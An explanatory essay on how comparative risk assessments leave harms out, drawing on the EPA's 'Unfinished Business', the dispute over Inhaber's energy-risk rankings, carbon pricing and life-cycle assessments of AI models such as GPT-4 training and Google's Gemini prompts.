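# Which harms get left out of AI risk comparisons, and why

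## How AI risks are compared and where a harm can drop out

A comparative risk assessment is a study that compares risks, systems or policies to determine which is worse. In artificial intelligence, researchers rank dangers such as cyberattacks and job losses, engineers compare the electricity and water that two models use, and officials weigh a proposed AI rule against leaving the law as it is. None of them can count every harm, so every study leaves some out. Often the omitted harms would not have changed the result, but sometimes including one would have reversed it.

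A harm is omitted from a comparison if it has no influence on the result. The people running the study may never have listed it, or they may have discussed it at length and then given it no weight.

### Harm and risk

Harm is damage to someone or something that matters, whether or not anyone has measured it. A job applicant rejected by a biased screening program is harmed even if she never learns why. Risk is a possible harm considered together with its likelihood and severity. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, also defines risk by likelihood and severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, describes understanding both as the main goal of risk assessment.

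Writers on AI often confuse risks with harms. In *Risks vs. Harms*, Pownall and Kanayama (2025) examined published lists of AI dangers and found that one from Microsoft classes "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, although a missing fail-safe hurts nobody until something goes wrong. Another list puts security breaches next to financial loss. A comparison built on such a list could count the same damage twice, once as the breach and once as the money stolen through it. Pownall and Kanayama also argue that companies prefer to talk about risk because it draws attention away from damage already done, but the lists are weak evidence of anyone's motives.

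Treating harms as risks can affect which harms get counted. The legal scholar Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), notes that risk analysis deals with future harm to whole populations, while a court usually deals with one person's past injury. Expressed mathematically, risk is the probability of an event multiplied by the size of the loss, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million comes to $1,000. A harm can't be included in this calculation unless its size is given a number, so countable harms tend to take precedence. Identity theft is fairly easy to observe and count, but a loss of dignity or autonomy is not. Averages can also hide a severe injury to a few people when many others gain modestly. Kaminski is describing a tendency, since some regulators assess risks in words instead of numbers.

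### Three kinds of study

A life-cycle assessment (LCA) adds up the environmental effects of a product from raw materials to disposal. For an AI model, these can include the effects of mining metals for chips, supplying a data centre with electricity and water, and scrapping old hardware. Analysts then express the effects per unit of service, such as one text prompt, so they can compare models of different sizes.

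A regulatory impact analysis (RIA) is a government study of the costs and benefits of a proposed rule. Officials express as many effects as they can in money and compare the totals. They describe the rest in words or physical units.

Where good data are lacking, researchers ask experts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and may revise their ratings. The severity scale ran from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). The results are the experts' beliefs about the next five years, not observed frequencies.

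### "Unfinished Business"

Analysts had compared activities by their risk of premature death for decades before such rankings guided public agencies, according to Resources' *Comparative Risk and the States*. Ranking air pollutants against each other was also not new, as Roberts reported in *Science* in 1990. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) broadened the comparison in 1987 with *Unfinished Business*, in which its staff tried to compare all the problems the agency might address, from oil spills to radon gas in homes.

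Morgenstern (1987), who ran the Environmental Protection Agency's Office of Policy Analysis, described how the agency compared environmental problems in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*. About 75 career managers and experts worked for some nine months on 31 problem areas, which mostly followed existing programmes and laws. They formed four groups by type of risk: cancer, other damage to health, ecological damage, and "welfare" effects such as poor visibility and damage to materials. Each group made its own ranking. Nobody combined the four rankings or decided that one type of risk outweighed another.

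The results show why that restraint was wise. No problem ranked high on all four lists or low on all four. Indoor radon ranked high for both kinds of health risk and low for ecological and welfare effects, while global warming ranked low for health and high for the other two. The cancer group knew of no mechanism by which a warmer climate would cause cancer and so could not identify any cancer risk from global warming, which someone who saw only the cancer list would have found at the bottom.

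By Morgenstern's own account, the project set aside four considerations. It did not ask:

- whether anyone could control a risk, technically or economically;
- whether people found a risk voluntary, familiar or fairly shared;
- what benefits society drew from the activities that caused the risk;
- whether the law or the public wanted the EPA to deal with it.

The groups also rated only the risk that remained with existing controls in place. A problem could therefore rank low because the agency was already spending heavily to control it. Morgenstern thought this was true of water pollution from industry and cities.

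The size of the project was one reason for these limits. Morgenstern acknowledged another, which was that leaving out controllability kept the results from translating directly into recommended priorities and so made the exercise less threatening to the managers taking part.

The cancer group warned readers not to treat its ranking as a list of priorities for regulation, but that distinction proved hard to maintain. In 1991 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, pointed out that the agency's work did not match the rankings. Hazardous waste sites, which the officials had judged a relatively low risk, received far more money and public attention than indoor air pollution or pesticides. Morgenstern wrote that nobody could be certain that moving effort towards the higher risks would help without a study of controllability. He added that he and his colleagues strongly suspected it would,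 because the first measures in a neglected field usually achieve the most for the money. This is a reasonable guess, but it is about controllability, which the project had left out.

The method still spread. The EPA promoted similar projects in several of its regions and in three pilot states, Washington, Colorado and Pennsylvania, according to the encyclopedia entry *Comparative Risk*. Konisky (1999) found in *Comparative Risk Projects* that public agencies at every level of government were using the method. According to a note by LSU Law, advocates of requiring cost-benefit analysis for all environmental protections later used "Unfinished Business" to support their case.

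### The steps of a comparison

Suppose a city wants a chatbot to answer questions about housing benefit and is comparing two. If whoever chooses the options leaves out the existing telephone help desk, the comparison won't show whether both chatbots do more harm than the desk did. Kaminski similarly criticizes risk regulation in general for usually assuming that a technology will be used and only needs fixing.

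Next the city draws a system boundary, which defines the stages and activities the study includes. The boundary might include only the chatbot's answers, or also the data centre and its power supply. Staff then list the harms they can think of within that boundary, such as wrong advice, leaked personal data and carbon emissions, and measure each in its own unit. Wrong answers per thousand and tonnes of carbon cannot be added together, so staff need a common scale, perhaps money or severity levels. Then they total the scores and report a result, which is generally much shorter than the analysis behind it.

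Each step can handle only what the earlier ones have passed on. A harm can drop out in four ways along this route.

### Never listed

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) covers a narrower range of risks than the 2025 edition. A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright among the issues that the earlier edition also addressed. Bengio and colleagues explain that they focus on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and that they intend the report to complement broader assessments such as that of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Still, a reader who compares the two editions and misses the footnote might think the omitted issues had become less serious.

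A list of harms can also leave some out because of where its cases come from. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) draws on the AI Incident Database, a collection of more than 1,200 reported events, and counts a case as AI harm only if the system's behaviour was directly linked to the damage. Energy use is rarely recorded as an incident, and neither is a slow decline in what pupils learn when they rely on AI too much. Hoffmann says both are worth studying but outside the scope of the work.

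Moving a harm from one category to another can change a ranking even when no harm is left out. The EPA cancer group counted certain cancer-causing particles and vapours as "hazardous air pollutants" rather than "criteria air pollutants", the common ones such as ozone and lead. Criteria air pollutants ranked 22nd, but the group noted that they would have ranked considerably higher with those substances included.

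### Listed but not measured

The same group listed non-ionising radiation, which radio transmitters give off, under the heading of radiation. The group had no data on this harm and left it out, so it had no effect on the ranking.

Missing numbers don't have to lead to this result. For workers' exposure to chemicals, the group had estimates for only four substances, which together caused about 250 cancers a year, but workers might be exposed to as many as 20,000. The estimate for indoor radon was 5,000 to 20,000 lung cancers a year. A ranking by the available figures would have put worker exposure far below radon. The group ranked the two joint first, reasoning that the four substances were a small part of the whole. This took the unmeasured harm into account but relied on judgement, and the group acknowledged that different members might have reached somewhat different conclusions.

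### Measured but not valued

A harm can be measured well in its own unit but still lack a value on the common scale used to compare harms. Morgenstern asked whether people care more about occasional mass deaths of fish in polluted rivers or about birds that fail to breed after exposure to pesticides. He wrote that even with accurate figures for both, the agency would not know how to value them.

A regulatory analysis might find that a rule on automated lending would cost banks $5 million and spare 20,000 people a wrongful refusal. If nobody has put a money value on a wrongful refusal, the total shows a loss of $5 million. The text mentions the 20,000 people, but the total would be the same if there were 200,000.

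### Valued but missing from the headline result

The experts in the Delphi study also rated the risk to AI welfare, meaning harm to AI systems themselves. Saeri and colleagues left those ratings out of their main chart, explaining that none of the ten areas of harm on the severity scale treated an AI system as something that could be harmed. Raters were told to adapt the column on human and civil rights, which many found difficult. Several said their scores reflected doubt about the framing rather than a view of how important the risk was.

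It was defensible for the team to withhold scores that the raters themselves distrusted, and the text disclosed the omission. But the problem began earlier, with a scale that didn't accommodate this kind of harm. Readers who see only the chart can't tell that anyone asked about it.

A headline figure can also hide part of a harm. In the study, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics (a race among developers or states) tied on average severity at 3.49 out of 5, but the experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and the second 16.6%. A table of average severity alone would omit this difference, though it may not be real because the margins of uncertainty overlap.

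### When an omission changes the answer

Suppose the city study counts 10 units of harm for chatbot A and 14 for chatbot B, so A looks better by 4. Let *a* be the harm the study missed in A, and *b* the harm it missed in B. The true totals are 10 + *a* and 14 + *b*, so A is worse only if *a* − *b* is greater than 4. The invented figures below illustrate this.

| Uncounted harm in A | Uncounted harm in B | True total for A | True total for B | Worse system |
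|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 14 | B |
| 3 | 0 | 13 | 14 | B |
| 7 | 1 | 17 | 15 | A |
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 44 | B |

If A is missing 7 units and B is missing 1, counting them reverses the ranking, but if each is missing 30, the order stays the same. The city can judge whether a gap of more than 4 between *a* and *b* is plausible, even without exact values for either. This is the idea behind break-even analysis, which calculates how large an unmeasured effect must be to change the decision.

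A harm that is equal in both systems therefore doesn't affect which of them is worse, but it does matter when the city asks whether either is acceptable. If the council will tolerate no more than 20 units, both chatbots pass on counted harm, but both far exceed the limit once the 30 uncounted units are added to each. B does 40% more counted harm than A, but only 10% more harm in total. And if the old help desk causes 25 units of harm, all of them counted, it looks like the worst of the three options but is actually the best.

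## What comparisons of energy sources left out

In the late 1970s, scientists argued about which harms to count when comparing energy sources. Herbert Inhaber, a scientific adviser to Canada's nuclear regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, published *Risk of Energy Production* in 1978. He compared the harm to human health from 11 ways of producing energy and concluded that solar and wind power were far more dangerous than nuclear power. Critics traced much of this result to harms he had counted for some energy sources but not for others.

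### Counting lost working days

In *Is Solar Power More Dangerous Than Nuclear?*, a summary for general readers, Inhaber argued that anyone who studies just one stage of energy production can make any source look worse than any other by picking the right stage. He therefore tried to include the whole cycle, from mining ore and making steel to building the plant, running it and disposing of waste. Sunlight and wind are weak sources of energy, so collecting them takes a lot of steel, glass and labour. Most of the danger he found in windmills came from ordinary mines and factories, not from loose blades.

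Inhaber measured harm in man-days lost to injury, illness or death. If mining 1,000 tons of coal takes 200 days of work, and each day worked causes 0.01 lost days on average, then each ton accounts for 0.002 lost days. He made similar calculations for the other stages, added up the results and divided the total by the energy produced, in megawatt-years. One megawatt-year is about 8.8 million kilowatt-hours.

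Inhaber counted every death as 6,000 lost days. He later acknowledged in *Relative Energy Risk* that this gives a 90-year-old who dies a week early from air pollution the same weight as a 20-year-old who dies in a coal mine. The choice matters most for coal and oil, because most of their harm came from air pollution.

Natural gas had the lowest total, about half that of nuclear power. The table shows the upper ends of Inhaber's ranges for five other sources.

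| Energy source | Days lost by workers | Days lost by the public | Total per megawatt-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 73 | 2,010 | 2,083 |
| Wind | 282 | 539 | 821 |
| Solar panels (photovoltaic) | 188 | 511 | 699 |
| Solar thermal electricity | 101 | 510 | 611 |
| Nuclear | 8.7 | 1.4 | 10 |

### The coal plant behind the windmill

The figures for harm to the public from wind and the two kinds of solar power are oddly similar, at 510 to 539 days. Smoke from making steel accounts for a little of that harm, but most of it comes from coal plants that Inhaber assumed would run when the sun wasn't shining or the wind wasn't blowing.

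Rogers and Templin, scientists at the National Research Council, which coordinated Canada's solar and wind research, calculated the effect of this assumption in *Errors in a Risk Assessment of Renewable Resources* (1980). Backup supplied power about 25% of the time but accounted for 86% of the risk of solar thermal electricity, 75% for solar panels and 64% for wind. In each case, backup added about 525 lost days, roughly a quarter of coal's total. Under the same rule, nuclear backup would have added fewer than three days.

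Nuclear plants also stop for repairs and refuelling, but Inhaber counted no harm from backup power for them. John Holdren, a specialist in energy risks at the University of California, Berkeley, led the best-known attack on the study, and his colleagues Ehrlich and Ehrlich (1979) set out his objections in *The "Inhaber Report", Part 1*. Every plant meant to run continuously needs backup. The solar and wind plants in the study already had built-in storage, so Ehrlich and Ehrlich thought they needed no more backup than coal or nuclear plants did. If a reactor had stood idle for a quarter of the year and coal had filled the gap, Inhaber's rule would have raised its total from 10 days to about 530, close to the 611 for solar thermal electricity.

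In the equal-boundary check, a reader takes each harm counted against one option and asks whether the analyst looked for the same harm in the others. The check doesn't settle whether backup power belongs in the comparison. Weaver (1979), in *Inhaber and the Limits of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, defended including it because the new systems were less reliable. That is reasonable if the service being compared is electricity at any hour, but then the analyst has to count every plant's backup.

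Holdren's side also disputed the role assumed for wind power, arguing that the first windmills would feed existing grids and save fuel whenever the wind blew, with no new coal plant to back them up. On that view, wind power should get credit for the coal it replaces. By Inhaber's own figures, the harm from coal was more than 2,000 lost days per megawatt-year.

Rogers and Templin thought the case for including backup was weak but legitimate. They objected more strongly to how Inhaber reported it. The full study discussed backup, but his article in the journal *Energy* and the press release did not mention it. His summary for general readers named backup as a source of public risk without saying that it made up most of the total.

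### What was left after removing the backup

Removing the backup does not reverse Inhaber's ranking, so the critics needed their other objections too. Without the backup, wind still has about 296 lost days, solar panels 175 and solar thermal electricity 86, all well above the 10 for nuclear power. Subtracting the electricity that the backup supplied as well would raise each of the three higher figures by about a third, to 395, 233 and 114.

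The largest discrepancy concerned the materials in a windmill, which Inhaber put at about 760 tonnes per megawatt-year. Rogers and Templin calculated 9.9 tonnes for a large American machine then under construction and 6.9 for a Canadian design. According to Ehrlich and Ehrlich, Inhaber had misread a table and then confused a plant's yearly output with its lifetime output. At one point his figures implied 380,000 tons of steel for a single four-megawatt generator. He had also assumed that a machine designed to run unattended would need the equivalent of eight maintenance staff.

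Rogers and Templin revised Inhaber's estimate for wind power by cutting materials by a factor of 100 and maintenance by a factor of 10, and by removing backup and storage. This lowered the estimate from 822 lost days to 11, about level with nuclear power. They said they did not believe the new figure either, because it still relied on the rest of Inhaber's analysis.

Rogers and Templin found a similar problem with solar heating. The Toronto house in Inhaber's analysis had 100 square metres of collectors and a 91-cubic-metre steel water tank. A standard design could supply the same heat with 36 square metres of collectors and a 3.2-cubic-metre tank, using far less steel. By also choosing a sunnier city and better equipment, Rogers and Templin brought the estimated risk of solar heating below that of nuclear power. They did this to show that the method was too uncertain to support a conclusion,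 not to prove that solar heating was safer.

Holdren's group also found inconsistent calculations. Ehrlich and Ehrlich reported that Inhaber had:

- counted construction risks for solar plants but not for conventional ones;
- counted the production of steel reinforcing rods twice;
- assumed that roofers and sheet-metal workers, who have unusually dangerous jobs, would do most of the work on renewable plants;
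- assumed that rock for dams and heat storage would travel as far as coal does.

Some of the errors overstated the harm from coal. A second letter from Berkeley headed *Letters/energy*, printed in *Science* in May 1979, showed that Inhaber had combined one level of sulphur pollution with deaths from a level five times higher. This inflated his estimate of the public harm from coal by a factor of 1.3. But because he used coal as backup for solar and wind, part of the error inflated his estimates for them too.

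An earlier letter from the consultancy Lemberg, *Letters/energy*, reversed the ranking by leaving out both backup and the risks of building the plants. This isn't a good correction, because excluding the same stages for every source can still leave out most of one source's harm. Most of the harm from a solar panel occurs during construction, while much of the harm from coal comes from mining and burning the fuel.

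The Lemberg letter also compared Inhaber's results with those of Caputo and co-workers, whose data he had relied on heavily. His estimates were about 100 times theirs for solar electricity and 15 times theirs for coal, but about the same for nuclear power. Errors that vary this much between energy sources can by themselves determine how the sources rank.

### Inhaber's reply

According to Ehrlich and Ehrlich, who were not neutral, Inhaber denied some of the errors and corrected others in later editions. He said he wanted to remove mistakes in a "rational and even-tempered manner" and that the corrections had not changed his general conclusions. He had already used the highest published risk estimates only for nuclear power, to avoid any suspicion of favouring it.

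In *Relative Energy Risk*, Inhaber replaced coal backup with a mix based on the national electricity supply and showed public risk with and without that backup. These changes answered part of the criticism. He conceded that the data were too uncertain to rank hydroelectricity and the six newer sources against each other, but he still ranked nuclear power as less risky than all of them.

Weaver, an editorial writer for the *Wall Street Journal*, thought the critics were angry because the method treated energy sources as morally comparable. Some of their language was abusive, and Holdren called the study the most incompetent technical document he had ever known adults to distribute. But the critics' tone has no bearing on the factor of 100 in the wind calculation. *Risky business*, a calmer article in *Environment*, criticised the study's assumptions and poorly documented data but treated its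 aims as worth pursuing.

### Weapons proliferation

Correcting all of these errors would still leave out the spread of nuclear weapons. Civilian nuclear programmes can give a country materials and skills that help it build a bomb. Two of Inhaber's papers gave reasons for leaving out proliferation, but neither reason concerned how large the harm might be. One paper grouped proliferation with climate change and resource depletion as matters that might affect health indirectly, and called them important but "not appropriate to the current discussion". The other, *Risk of Producing Energy*, written with Caton and Gove, said that proliferation was probably of only limited interest to the public.

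The second check is whether a large harm is missing from the total. Proliferation needs this check because the risk comes almost entirely from nuclear power, so it doesn't cancel out in the comparison. A rough calculation shows how small a probability of war could matter. Excluding backup and the electricity it supplied, Inhaber's solar thermal plant caused about 104 more lost days per megawatt-year than nuclear power. For a hundred large reactors producing 100,000 megawatt-years annually, that difference comes to about 1,730 deaths a year. If those reactors raised the yearly chance of a war that kills 10 million people by about one in 5,800, the expected deaths from the two sources would be equal.

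Nobody can measure a probability like that, and civilian programmes may well add less. But giving proliferation no weight in a health ranking amounts to assuming that they add nothing. *Energy Production Risks*, a 1981 article in *Risk Analysis*, attributed part of the wider dispute to omitted indirect risks and incorrect descriptions of the systems being compared.

### The hidden costs of energy

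Inhaber also left out climate change, which made natural gas look better than it otherwise would have. Thirty years later, an American committee with far better data ran into the same difficulty. According to the preface to the National Research Council's *Hidden Costs of Energy* (2010), Congress had asked for a study of the health, environmental, security and infrastructure costs that energy prices leave out.

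The committee released its findings in October 2009. It estimated the damage from energy in the United States at $120 billion for 2005, mostly harm to health from power stations and vehicles. The National Academies' news release, *Report Examines Hidden Costs of Energy Production and Use* (2009), states that this figure did not include climate change, damage to ecosystems, some pollutants such as mercury, or risks to national security, all four of which the committee had examined.

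The study left climate damage out of its $120 billion total because estimates ranged too widely, from 0.1 to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour of coal power. This effectively counted climate damage as zero, even though the lowest estimate was above zero. In *Hidden Costs of Energy*, a review of the study, Auffhammer (2011) therefore called the total a strict lower bound.

A coal plant emits about a ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, which is 1,000 kilowatt-hours. If each ton does $30 of damage, the climate cost is 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. The committee had put coal's other damage at 3.2 cents, so including climate change roughly doubles the total to 6.2 cents, more than half of the roughly 10 cents that electricity sold for.

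Including climate damage changes the estimate for natural gas much more than the one for coal. The committee put gas's non-climate damage at only 0.16 cents per kilowatt-hour, a twentieth of coal's. Its climate damage was about half of coal's, or 1.5 cents at $30 a ton, which raises its total tenfold. Coal is still worse than gas, but less than four times as bad instead of 20 times. A government choosing between gas and wind would learn little from the non-climate figure alone.

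The omitted climate damage was also likely to grow. The committee expected coal's non-climate damage to fall to 1.7 cents per kilowatt-hour by 2030, while the damage from each ton of carbon dioxide rose by 50% to 80%. If emissions per kilowatt-hour stayed the same, climate change would then make up about three-quarters of coal's external cost.

### An official price for carbon

The social cost of carbon is the monetary value of the damage that one more ton of carbon dioxide does over time. In 2008 a U.S. appeals court rejected a federal fuel-economy rule partly because officials had assigned no value to cuts in carbon emissions. The court accepted that estimates varied but held that the value was certainly not zero.

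A federal working group set a central price of about $21 a ton in 2010. The first Trump administration cut it to between $1 and $7, largely by counting only damage inside the United States and giving less weight to future losses. The Biden administration restored an interim price of $51 in 2021, and the EPA adopted about $190 in 2023. The table applies these prices to the committee's coal figures without adjusting for inflation.

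| Damage per ton of carbon dioxide | Climate cost per kilowatt-hour of coal power | Total with other damage |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 0 cents | 3.2 cents |
| $21 (2010) | 2.1 cents | 5.3 cents |
| $51 (2021) | 5.1 cents | 8.3 cents |
| $190 (2023) | 19 cents | 22.2 cents |

On January 20, 2025, President Trump's order "Unleashing American Energy" disbanded the working group that estimated the cost of greenhouse gas damage and withdrew its estimates. In May the White House budget office told agencies not to put a money value on that damage unless the law plainly required it. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had been the legal basis for its limits on vehicle emissions.

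Federal analysts therefore have no standard price for the carbon from a new gas plant, including one that serves an AI data centre. An EPA analysis would now also omit most of the 3.2 cents, because in 2026 the agency stopped putting money values on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The evidence for a carbon price had grown since 2009, so the price was removed because of a decision about what officials may count, not because the damage was found to be small.

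### Deaths per unit of electricity

Most public comparisons now use deaths per terawatt-hour, which is a billion kilowatt-hours. Hannah Ritchie's widely cited figures at Our World in Data are 24.6 deaths for coal, 18.4 for oil, 4.6 for biomass (fuel from plants), 2.8 for gas and 1.3 for hydropower. The figures for wind, nuclear and solar power are between 0.02 and 0.04, too close to rank with confidence.

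Inhaber's upper estimates of lost days convert back to about 40 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal, 16 for wind and 0.2 for nuclear power. His figure for coal is close to the modern one, but his figure for wind is about 400 times the modern one.

Ritchie's figures include deaths from accidents and air pollution. The nuclear figure covers the disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima, and a single Chinese dam failure in 1975 accounts for most of the hydropower figure. Deaths are not counted in quite the same way for every energy source. The estimates for fossil fuels come from a 2007 study of European plants, while those for wind and solar come from records of reported accidents, which can miss a lone worker who falls from a roof. Still, the figure for coal is more than a thousand times the figure for solar, and missed falls are unlikely to close that gap.

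The figures exclude illness that doesn't kill, damage to ecosystems, weapons proliferation and future deaths from climate change. Ritchie shows greenhouse gas emissions separately, next to the death rates. Adding climate deaths would only make coal look worse compared with wind, so leaving them out doesn't change which of the two ranks as safer.

Counting deaths from climate change can reverse the ranking of gas and biomass. Without those deaths, gas causes 1.8 fewer deaths per terawatt-hour than biomass. But generating that much electricity from gas emits about half a million tons of carbon dioxide, while the National Academies described life-cycle emissions from biomass as negligible by comparison (this depends on the plants growing back). Gas would be worse than biomass if a million tons of carbon dioxide caused more than about four deaths. In *The Mortality Cost of Carbon* (2021), Daniel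 Bressler estimated about 226 by the end of the century if emissions stayed high.

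## What life-cycle assessments of AI count

Inhaber's whole-cycle approach to energy is close to life-cycle assessment (LCA), which environmental engineers use for ordinary products. Since 2019 researchers have applied parts of the method to AI models. In an LCA, analysts state a goal, choose a unit of service and draw the system boundary. They then list the energy and materials that cross the boundary and convert the list into types of damage. Readers can't tell from a headline figure, such as 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide per prompt, which harms the analysts left out during these steps.

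### The goal and the functional unit

The goal of a life-cycle assessment (LCA) determines whether the analyst divides up existing damage or predicts new damage. In an attributional LCA, the analyst estimates a product's share of current emissions, water use and other effects. In a consequential LCA, the analyst estimates how the totals would change if people made or used more of the product. In *More than Carbon*, Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025) took the attributional approach to the Nvidia A100, a chip widely used to train AI models. They chose it because they wanted to understand the current effects of training, not how markets respond to demand, and thought policymakers and other non-specialists would find the results easier to interpret. As a result, the study can't include damage that occurs because AI changes what people do.

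The unit of service is called the functional unit. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) used two units for this French model, an hour of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip and the full pre-training run, in which the model learned from a huge collection of text. The French company Mistral AI used a 400-token reply in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025). Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models process.

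A figure for the impact of one AI reply doesn't account for how many replies are generated. Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026), in *Measured from the feed*, therefore estimated the effects of a whole year of specialised text-to-video services worldwide. They point to video streaming, where a higher resolution raises total energy use but lowers the energy per gigabyte, so the per-gigabyte figure improves while the damage grows.

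### Which stages fall inside the boundary

*From Cradle to Cloud* (2026) reviews 61 works published between 2019 and 2025 on AI's environmental effects. It divides the life of an AI system into eight stages and records which stages each work analysed in substance. A work could count towards several stages.

| Stage | Works covering it, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Inference (answering users' requests) | 36 |
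| Training | 31 |
| Building and running infrastructure | 25 |
| Manufacturing hardware | 20 |
| Experimentation | 8 |
| End of life | 8 |
| Creating datasets | 5 |
| Post-training, as a separate stage | 0 |

These numbers show what researchers have studied and do not measure where the damage occurs. The reviewers also had to use judgement because some authors use "training" to mean several stages at once.

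The 25 works on infrastructure make coverage look better than it is. In most of them, the data centre is treated as a multiplier on the computers' electricity. If a site uses 1.2 kilowatt-hours for every kilowatt-hour that reaches the computers, the estimate rises by 20% to cover cooling and power conversion. This leaves out the building's concrete, steel and cooling equipment.

Post-training covers the work that turns a newly trained model into a useful product, such as fine-tuning it on examples or compressing it. Despite the zero in the table, some studies may have included the electricity for this work under training, but readers can't check. Many organisations adapt the same model, and according to *From Cradle to Cloud*, the combined energy they use to do so can rival or exceed that of the original training run.

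Assessments leave out experimentation because researchers usually report only the final run, not the trials that led to it. Reports on large language models suggest that the trials can use at least as much computing as the final run, in which case leaving them out would miss at least half of the total. The reviewers also write that this omission can understate life-cycle effects by "several orders of magnitude", but their evidence for that comes from automated searches through many model designs and is a poor guide to ordinary development.

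### From an inventory to types of damage

An inventory lists physical quantities, such as kilowatt-hours of electricity, litres of water and grams of copper. Chip makers publish few of these, so analysts often borrow figures from ordinary servers. Falk and colleagues took an A100 apart instead. They used hot sulphuric acid to expose the silicon inside some components, and ground up and dissolved parts to measure their metal content. Replacing borrowed figures with these measurements raised the carbon estimate by less than 2%, but raised the estimate for depletion of minerals and metals by about 33%.

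Next, the analyst multiplies each quantity by a factor that expresses its contribution to an impact category. For resource depletion, the common unit is a kilogram of antimony, a scarce metal. Extracting a kilogram of gold counts as 2.35 kilograms of antimony, while a kilogram of copper counts as 0.000000161, so gold counts for about 15 million times as much. A substance without a factor adds nothing to the result, however much of it the factory uses.

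Most AI studies measure only energy and carbon, and fewer than 20% of the works in the review report water use. Falk and colleagues calculated the impacts of training GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, in 16 categories. Electricity used during training caused 96% of the climate impact, but manufacturing caused 94% of the human toxicity linked to cancer. Most of the manufacturing toxicity came from the heatsink, a block that carries heat away from the chip and is 98% copper by weight. Measuring only carbon would therefore have made the factories and mines seem unimportant.

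OpenAI had not published how much computing GPT-4 took, so Falk and colleagues used 57 million chip-hours, based on leaked, unofficial estimates of 54 to 60 million. They multiplied the damage from one chip-hour by the number of chip-hours, so an error in that number would change every total in proportion but would not affect the 96% and 94% shares. Those shares depend on the electricity supply and on how long and how intensively each chip runs. For BLOOM, a model trained on France's low-carbon electricity, use accounted for 87% of the climate impact.

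A large share of a category also doesn't necessarily mean a large harm. To compare categories, Falk and colleagues divided each total by one person's yearly allowance, based on estimates of what the planet can sustain. Training GPT-4 used the climate allowance of 11,522 people and the cancer-toxicity allowance of 708, so climate remained the bigger problem by this measure. The comparison covered 15 of the 16 categories measured, leaving out land use because nobody had developed an allowance for it.

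The toxicity figure's unit also doesn't show whether one person suffers severe harm or a million suffer slight harm, or where they live. The researchers counted only the chip's card, not the rest of the server or the building. They left out illegal dumping of electronic waste because their databases cover only legal disposal. Even the carbon result for making the chip differed by about 50% when they tried another database.

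### Google's median prompt

In August 2025 Google published *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which gives energy, carbon and water figures for a text prompt to the Gemini assistant. The researchers measured electricity across the company's working machines, which outside researchers can't do. They put the median prompt in May 2025 at 0.24 watt-hours, about what a television uses in nine seconds.

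| What used the electricity | Watt-hours per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips while working | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready for busy periods | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other data-centre overhead | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.24 |

Many earlier studies measured little more than the first row. When Google's researchers copied that approach, counting only working AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres, they got 0.10 watt-hours. Their own broader boundary gave a result 2.4 times as high. They argue that companies should all use the same broad boundary, so that buyers can compare products and engineers have a reason to reduce waste everywhere, including in idle machines.

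They also reported leaving out users' phones and computers, and the internet outside Google's network, because Google doesn't control them. They excluded data-centre networking as negligible and left training and data storage to future work. Control is a sensible basis for deciding what a company should manage, but the electricity a phone uses does the same damage whoever controls the phone. Lack of control also doesn't explain why they left out training, which Google does control.

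Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, praised the detail of the measurements but said they exclude training, a major gap for anyone interested in the full life cycle. He also noted that "Gemini Apps" does not include other Google AI products, such as the AI summaries in Google's search engine.

The median also leaves out part of the total. Google's researchers calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind the assistant, ranked the models by that average, and reported the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. They chose the median because a few unusually demanding prompts can distort a mean. Suppose one model answers 60% of prompts at 0.2 watt-hours each, a second answers 30% at 0.5, and a third answers 10% at 5. The median is 0.2 and the mean is 0.77. If the third model's energy use per prompt doubled, the median would stay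 the same while the mean rose to 1.27. The median describes a typical prompt well, but multiplying it by the number of prompts gives the wrong total.

The figure also covers only text. Coignion and colleagues estimated that the chips use 24.4 watt-hours to generate one short video. That is about 170 times the 0.14 watt-hours that Google's AI chips use for a median text prompt. If users asked for one video for every 170 text prompts, the chips' electricity use would double, but the published figure would not change.

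### Two ways to count the same electricity

Google calculated its figure of 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent using market-based accounting, which counts emissions from the power a company has contracted to buy, wherever the power station is. Location-based accounting instead uses the average emissions of the grids that supply the company's data centres. A data centre on a coal-heavy grid can therefore have low market-based emissions if its owner buys enough wind power elsewhere.

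Elsworth and colleagues report 2024 emission factors of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour under the market-based method and 345 under the location-based method. They publish only the market-based result per prompt, but their data are enough to calculate the location-based one. Under either method, manufacturing the hardware and a few smaller sources add about 0.010 grams per prompt.

| Method | Electricity | Hardware and other sources | Total per prompt |
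|---|---|---|---|
| Market-based | 0.023 g | 0.010 g | 0.03 g |
| Location-based | 0.083 g | 0.010 g | 0.09 g |

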